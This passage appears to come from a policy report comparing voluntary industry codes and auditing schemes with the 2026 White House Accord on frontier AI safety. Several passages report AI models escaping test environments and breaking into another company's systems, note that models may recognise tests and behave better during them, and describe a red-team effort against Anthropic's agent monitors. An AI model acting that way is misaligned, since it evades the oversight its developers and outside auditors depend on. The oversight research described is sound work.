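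Internal use is another gap that standards have partly filled. Maheshwari and colleagues note that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The EU code covers internal use, but so do SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so both state legislatures addressed a risk that the experts had noticed.

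The EU code requires the full assessment only by release, so a company can spend weeks using a powerful model on its own research and code before completing the assessment. In November 2026 a British parliamentary committee listed weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommended legislation, but added that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

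## Studies of voluntary codes in other industries

Other industries adopted voluntary codes long before AI developers did, and some of them have data on harm that frontier AI lacks. US chemical plants have reported their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, two years before the industry's trade association adopted a code. Many plants belonged to companies outside the association, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Frontier AI has hardly any comparison group, since most leading American developers have signed several codes.

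Engineers understand the hazards of a chemical plant better than those of an AI model, so the results may not apply exactly to frontier AI. But they show what companies do after joining a code that leaves them a lot of discretion.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The American chemical industry created a code called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made following the code a condition of membership.

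*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, which has a lot in common with today's AI codes. It listed over 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. The pollution section required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a programme to save office paper could have satisfied it. A board member of the industry association that ran the code called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed a self-assessment every year, but no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

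King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They scored the plant by how far this total was above or below their estimate of normal emissions for a plant of its size and type. They counted a firm as improving if its plants' average score fell from one year to the next.

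Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread between firms) of 0.8. Over six years, that would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left the code. They found no significant effect, but few firms joined or left during the period, so the test could easily have missed one. They were therefore more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

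The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and the members' by only about 2. A study of members alone would have missed this difference and might have credited the code with their improvement. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it reduced pollution by putting pressure on non-members, but in a comparison of the two groups, this benefit counts against the code.

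The other difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than other firms of their size and type. Perhaps they joined because they found pollution hard to cut, in which case the code didn't cause their slow progress. Or they may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them seem to pollute more.

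Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its membership would also cover a plant in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. The researchers can use the pressure in New Jersey to predict whether the Louisiana plant is in the programme, then examine how pollution varies with that prediction. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

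The method assumes that what Dow learns at a plant in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up its plants in Louisiana. If it does, the results would be too favourable to the code, though neither version of the study found that membership reduced pollution. An early version, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no significant effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year at the time, so joining would have offset about four years of reductions.

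The two versions give very different estimates for the same years, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But neither found an average reduction, nor did King and Lenox, who used a different method.

### Accidents and outside certification

The same code seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) again used instrumental variables, with data on 2,963 plants. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate was 0.66.

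The smaller estimate, 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, is probably safer to rely on. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* count accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants and other plants had 1.12, so the code appears to reduce accidents only after an adjustment for how dangerous the members' plants were. The larger estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code, nearly four times the rate at other companies. That estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The smaller estimate would still be a fall of nearly 30%.

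The authors attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what each costs the company. An accident raises a company's insurance and legal bills, managers can prevent many accidents just by being attentive, and workers have their own reasons to help. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and might save the company nothing, because several of the pollutants were unregulated. In the delegation model's terms, the companies' bias was small for accidents and large for pollution.

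If AI companies behave similarly, a voluntary code should work better against model theft, in which the developer loses its own property, than against misuse that harms other people, though nobody has tested this.

Critics had blamed the lack of outside checks, and the industry eventually added some. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply to King and Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed outside certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

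*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. It compared members with non-members before and after third-party certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

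Certifiers examined a company's management system, so a company could pass without reducing its emissions. The certifiers may also have been lenient because the companies paid them, a problem economists have since studied in a field experiment.

Responsible Care's poor results were in line with those of other voluntary environmental programmes. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of such programmes from 1999 to 2007 and found disappointing results overall, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall partly blamed weak goals. A company outside a programme may set itself stronger goals than the programme requires, so a member can meet every requirement and still do worse than that company.

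### ISO 14001 and the value of inspection

The evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on emissions. Companies have to review a site's environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way of correcting problems. They may declare their own compliance, but the standards organisation strongly encourages outside audits. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* puts the cost of setting up and auditing the system at $25,000 to over $100,000 per site.

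Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, and concluded that sites certified to ISO 14001 complied with the law better than they would have without joining the programme. Their second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified sites also reduced their emissions more than others, even though the programme's monitoring and sanctions are weak. Both studies controlled for the sites' earlier records and tried to correct for the fact that sites chose whether to join. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found a narrower benefit among manufacturers of transport equipment. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of sites with the highest releases, and it didn't reduce off-site releases.

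Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 works because regulators and other outsiders respect the certificate, which makes it worth paying for. They also credit the audits, but that explanation is less convincing now that audits have made no measurable difference to Responsible Care. Companies' reasons for joining may matter more. Responsible Care came with membership in a trade association that also provided lobbying and other services, so a chemical company could join without caring about the code. ISO 14001 offers little besides the certificate, and a company has to do expensive work to get it. A developer that signs an AI pledge mainly to stay on good terms with a government is more like the chemical companies than the companies that seek ISO 14001 certification.

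In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep commitments to police themselves. Their data covered US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had made such a commitment. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, but also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

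These two results are compatible. Regular inspection of everyone makes an empty promise risky, while a company that signs because a regulator has just threatened it may only want the threat to go away. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through in either case. In a related paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. They found strong evidence of this only for facilities with clean records.

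The European Commission offers fewer requests for information to companies that sign the AI code. The American results support rewarding companies that have already shown they comply, but not companies that have only signed. They also suggest that the Commission should monitor the whole industry closely, because each signatory's effort depends partly on whether its rivals face inspection too.

A legal duty to plan may achieve more than a voluntary commitment. In the 1990s, 14 US states required plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them, an example of what Coglianese and Lazer later described as management-based regulation. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares just over 31,000 plants and finds larger falls in toxic releases at those that had to plan. The studies of Responsible Care covered different plants and used different methods, so comparing the results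 gives only weak evidence that the legal duty made the difference.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. All of them joined. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities visits a plant, watches the staff at work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but at a yearly meeting the chief executives see how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

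A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs the institute and can close a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of the institute, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given its own assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the institute needed the regulator. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator learned that control room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's criticism helped to force out the top executives only after the shutdown, when the institute addressed it to the company's board.

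Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. But the regulator also tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at plants after Three Mile Island, and no utility stayed outside the institute to serve as a comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that concentrated industries typically lack such a comparison because nearly every firm joins at the same time. Rees believed that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but his evidence is a detailed history of one industry and cannot separate the institute's effect from the regulator's.

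The institute's reviews and the regulator's inspections both missed damage to the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

### Electricity standards before and after the 2003 blackout

Power companies on the same grid depend on each other physically, because one company's failure can cut off another's customers. After a large blackout in 1965, the American industry set up a reliability council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary operating standards. By the late 1990s, growing competition between power companies was making them less willing to comply, and NERC itself was asking Congress to make the standards binding, but the legislation stalled.

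On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room, so operators did not realise how serious the problem was. Within hours, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint US-Canadian government task force found that FirstEnergy and the regional grid coordinator had violated several voluntary reliability standards, and its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

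Congress made electric reliability standards mandatory in 2005. Industry experts still draft the standards and the industry votes on them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve them. The commission can send a draft back or order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to address a problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that broke a standard. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the 2003 blackout, although the industry had been writing voluntary versions of them for decades.

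No blackout as large as the one in 2003 occurred in the next decade and a half. This is weak evidence that the mandatory standards worked, because blackouts of that size had already been decades apart. The evidence against the voluntary standards is stronger, because they already covered the kinds of failure that caused the blackout and the companies had not followed them.

Leaving the drafting to industry can also delay mandatory rules, even when a regulator has the power to demand them. After a cold spell in Texas froze power plants and caused outages in February 2011, federal staff and NERC recommended that plants prepare better for winter, and the industry adopted a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 a worse storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to it. The first mandatory standard on preparing plants for cold weather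 did not take effect until 2023, although the federal commission could have ordered NERC to write one earlier.

### The EU code on disinformation

The closest precedent for the EU's AI code is its Code of Practice on Disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the first version in October 2018. They promised, for example, to label political advertisements, act against fake accounts and give researchers access to data. The promises were not legally binding, and each company chose which ones to make.

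The European Commission reviewed the code in 2020. It found that platforms applied the commitments inconsistently, used different definitions and had no common indicators of success. The platforms also decided what to report, so officials often couldn't check whether a measure had worked. A group of media regulators from the member states reached similar conclusions.

A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. The largest platforms now had to report every six months, with figures for each country. Companies could still choose which commitments to make. Twitter left in May 2023, some months after Elon Musk bought it.

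By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from disinformation. Twitter, later renamed X, therefore still had legal duties after it left the code. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against it, partly over how it dealt with manipulated information.

The code's signatories commissioned a pilot study of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, which reported in 2023 that disinformation was easiest to find on X, the only one of the six whose owner was not a signatory. The code may explain the difference, but this was the first measurement of its kind, so nobody knows whether X was already the worst platform while it was a signatory. The large staff cuts that Musk made before X left the code could also explain the difference.

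In July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can now use it as a benchmark to judge whether a platform meets its duties, and the yearly audits the Act requires also cover a platform's commitments under the code. Some companies cut back their commitments before the change. Google, for instance, told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. Kutterer and Karathanasis feared that the same would happen with the AI code. But a company that signs the AI code's Safety and Security Chapter accepts all ten commitments, so it could escape one only by leaving the whole chapter or if the Commission agreed to a weaker text.

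### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

| Programme | Sanctions | Outside checks | Shared reputation | Number of firms | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Expulsion possible, never used in the 1990s | None required | Strong | 130 to 160 in the main study | No reduction in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Expulsion possible | Compulsory certification | Strong | Well over 100 | No detectable further improvement |
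| ISO 14001 | Loss of certificate | Audits, usually by outsiders | Through the certificate | Over 36,000 sites worldwide in 2001 | Better legal compliance; lower emissions in some studies |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Higher premiums; regulator can close plants | Peer review and government inspectors | Very strong | A few dozen at first | Far fewer emergency shutdowns; no comparison group |
| Electricity standards before 2007 | None | Reviews by the industry's own council | Strong | Hundreds | Violations contributed to the 2003 blackout |
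| Electricity standards from 2007 | Fines | NERC and a federal regulator | Strong | Over a thousand | No comparable cascade for many years; slow to cover cold weather |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 to 2025 | None for breaking the code | Commission reviewed companies' reports | Moderate | A handful of large platforms | Effect unknown |

Frontier AI clearly meets one condition, a small number of firms. The chairs of the EU code had 5 to 15 providers in mind. That is few enough for peer pressure to work and for a regulator to know each company well, although the number may grow.

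AI companies also partly share a reputation. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict regulation for all of them, just as another meltdown would have threatened every nuclear utility. But most nuclear utilities had local monopolies, so they could let another utility's engineers inspect their plants without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn trade secrets worth billions. Peer review on the nuclear model would therefore be much harder to arrange, and antitrust law might limit what penalties the companies could agree on.

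Among the AI codes, only the EU's has credible sanctions behind it. Insurers used the nuclear institute's grades in setting premiums, but they have no accepted grade for AI developers to use in the same way.

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who can judge a company's performance. The EU code's independent evaluators and the AI Office could fill this role if they have enough access and expertise. But academics exposed the weakness of Responsible Care by using public emissions data. They could not repeat that study for frontier AI, because reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office and companies publish only summaries of their risk assessments.

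## An experiment on auditors and the 2026 White House accord

When the public can't see a company's data, it has to rely on auditors who can, and the company usually hires them. Chemical companies in Responsible Care paid their own certifiers, and certification made no detectable difference to emissions, but the studies could not show whether the payments were the reason. A field experiment in India gives a much clearer answer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed how some industrial plants got their auditors and kept the existing arrangement at the others.

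### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. They send their report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

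The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards achieved little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator was ignoring them.

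### What the experiment changed and found

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the usual one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements.
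- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges visited some plants under the usual system without warning their auditors. For fine particles in chimney gases, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

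The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

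More honest audits hardly raised the share of readings within the legal limit, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. Those plants probably responded most because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings less than 50% above the limit.

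Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve alone. They think the changes depend on each other. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work, and checks would achieve less if plants could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring him. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the plants or auditors might have corrupted the back-checkers too.

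At a textile plant, a second inspector can repeat a measurement of fine particles with the same equipment, and the law sets a limit. Nobody has set a comparable limit on how much help a frontier AI model may give a novice with a pathogen. Two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about how much help a model gives, so a mismatch between their results would be much weaker evidence of cheating. Unannounced visits also lose some of their value if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

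Another difference is that few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Evaluators may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where they need to learn a client's business. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations but, citing recent American history, suggest that concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

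The size of the improvement in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to what independent audits would achieve in AI, but the reason for it is more likely to apply there too. An evaluator who needs a developer's next contract has much the same incentive to be lenient as an auditor who needs a plant's. In Gujarat, professional qualifications and the threat of losing a certificate did not overcome that incentive.

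### The terms of the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on auditors for one of its four commitments. President Trump and the company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is a two-page document, including a page of signatures, under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

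1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
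4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Mascellino links the wording on hacking to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models had escaped their test environments. The signers also promised to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices.

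The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Reports in September gave Musk's company as xAI, but the White House listed it as SpaceX in its December statement. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have signed the whole EU code. Meta refused to sign the EU code but signed the accord, which carries no fines and leaves most of the details to the signers.

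The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
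| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

The last item is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement as saying only that companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

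The deadlines also come in an awkward order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards in place, so an auditor may have to agree a fee and a scope before knowing what the controls should achieve. The board committee could meet on time with no audit reports to read.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures, but the published terms don't give them access to each other's audits.

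Other laws still apply, so a company that advertised an audit it never had might break the federal ban on deceiving customers, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. But Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noted that the commission was not among them.

### The Accord compared with Gujarat

| | Gujarat's usual system | The experiment | The Accord |
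|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Presumably the company |
| Who may audit | Certified teams | Certified teams | Undecided |
| Who re-checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely in practice | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Nobody so far |
| Who sees the result | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The board committee; publication undecided |
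| Which standard applies | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | The company's own controls; minimum standards still to come |
| What follows a bad result | Possible fine, closure or loss of power | The same | The company should fix the problem; no penalty |

The Accord is much closer to Gujarat's usual system than to the experiment, and in some respects it is weaker than that system. Gujarat at least certified its auditors, limited how long they could stay with a client, and sent their reports to a regulator that could close a plant.

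The comparison is slightly unfair because the Accord is new and could still add such rules. Its six signers are also among the most closely watched companies in the world, unlike a small textile plant in Surat. An auditor who approved bad controls at OpenAI would risk public disgrace if those controls failed. But the auditor is paid now, and a failure may take years to appear or never become public.

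The scope of an audit matters as much as who pays for it. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so two companies with very different controls could both pass. A company could also pass with controls that work as designed but would not stop a determined attacker. Responsible Care's certifiers faced the same problem.

The auditor's job is not quite settled. Under the September text, auditors assess whether the controls work, but under the December statement, companies hire them "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves.

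The signers could fix some of these problems without waiting for Congress. They already meet to set standards, so they could agree to pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the evaluators for a few years at a time. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the first one's tests without warning. The results would still go to company boards. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors, which limits how independent any board committee can be.

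### The auditors' complaint and the case for starting now

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might even assess controls it helped design, or agree to leave a major risk out of its report. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships beforehand, use defined criteria and have independent reviewers check their work.

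Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that already provides accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes a similar case, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This argument also serves established firms, but it fairly describes what happened in Gujarat, where the usual price of an audit had fallen well below the cost of measuring the pollution.

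Defenders of the Accord can argue that weak audits now are better than strong audits that Congress never requires. "It is that this is a start," Zuckerberg said of the agreement, as Duball reported. An early start also gives auditors the access they need to learn how to examine a frontier developer, and companies will discover which information they can safely share.

Governments have often passed laws only after a disaster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the United States did not require drugs to be approved before sale until a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

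Gujarat's audit system shows that a weak scheme won't necessarily improve by itself. It had been running for 13 years when the experiment began, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that it produced unreliable information. Plants got cheap reports and auditors got fees, so neither had much reason to press for change. A voluntary audit scheme is more likely to improve if its members set a date for deciding who may audit and who pays, but the December deadlines do not include such a date.

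Legislation is now also an alternative to a voluntary scheme. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules. That gives the audit a legal standard, although the developer still chooses its auditor.

### What a frontier AI audit would need

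Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to information that the public can't see. Some of them work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they too have an interest in the answer. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

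| Level | Length | Access and purpose | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system through an interface, with limited internal information | Possible now |
| 2 | At least several months | Deeper access to systems, extensive internal documents, interviews with staff | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
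| 4 | Continuous | Enough knowledge of systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception by the developer. The Accord does not specify a level, so an audit lasting a few weeks could satisfy it.

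The auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. For example, an audit might confirm that a public chatbot refuses to discuss pathogens, while staff use a more capable model without the same filter, or the company might relax the filter a week after the audit. The Accord's scope is sensible in this respect, since its controls are meant to cover training as well as deployment.

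To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine. The collapse of the energy company Enron showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. A specialist AI evaluator with six potential clients would face that danger from the start.

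Their proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It would partly fill the role of the back-checks in Gujarat. It is modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002. The reform that created the board left companies free to hire their own auditors, and Congress did not make rotation of auditors compulsory, although three former heads of the securities regulator supported doing so. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Assigning auditors to AI companies would therefore go further than established practice in finance.

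Access is the other main difficulty, because most outside evaluators have tested models through an interface, which reveals little about how a developer uses its models internally. Charnock and colleagues propose putting evaluators inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work.

Two trials in 2026 showed what outside reviewers can achieve and how much their work depends on the time and access they are given. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. They couldn't query the model involved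 or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The heads of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, permanently in Anthropic's case. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators continuously assess at least how developers monitor internal agents, how they limit what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. Developers should have to explain to the evaluators any refusal to provide information. The evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions.

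Working inside a company could also make evaluators more sympathetic to it. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when the rules changed. But under the new rules, the firms did not depend on the plant they audited for their pay or their next job, and they knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. An embedded evaluator would need similar protection, especially if the developer can end the arrangement when it dislikes a report.

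Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, as the Accord does. As embedded assessments mature, they would also have evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government agency if the company has not dealt with them. The Accord has no such step, and the agency would need legal powers to do more than ask the company to reconsider.

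## Scoring studies of what AI companies disclose

Outsiders mostly have to judge AI companies by their public documents until evaluators get access to the companies and publish what they find. Several groups have scored these documents against the companies' promises or an ideal of good practice. The scores largely measure what a company has written down, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one with a long safety policy.

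### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each of which rewords a passage of the original text as a yes-or-no question. The commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

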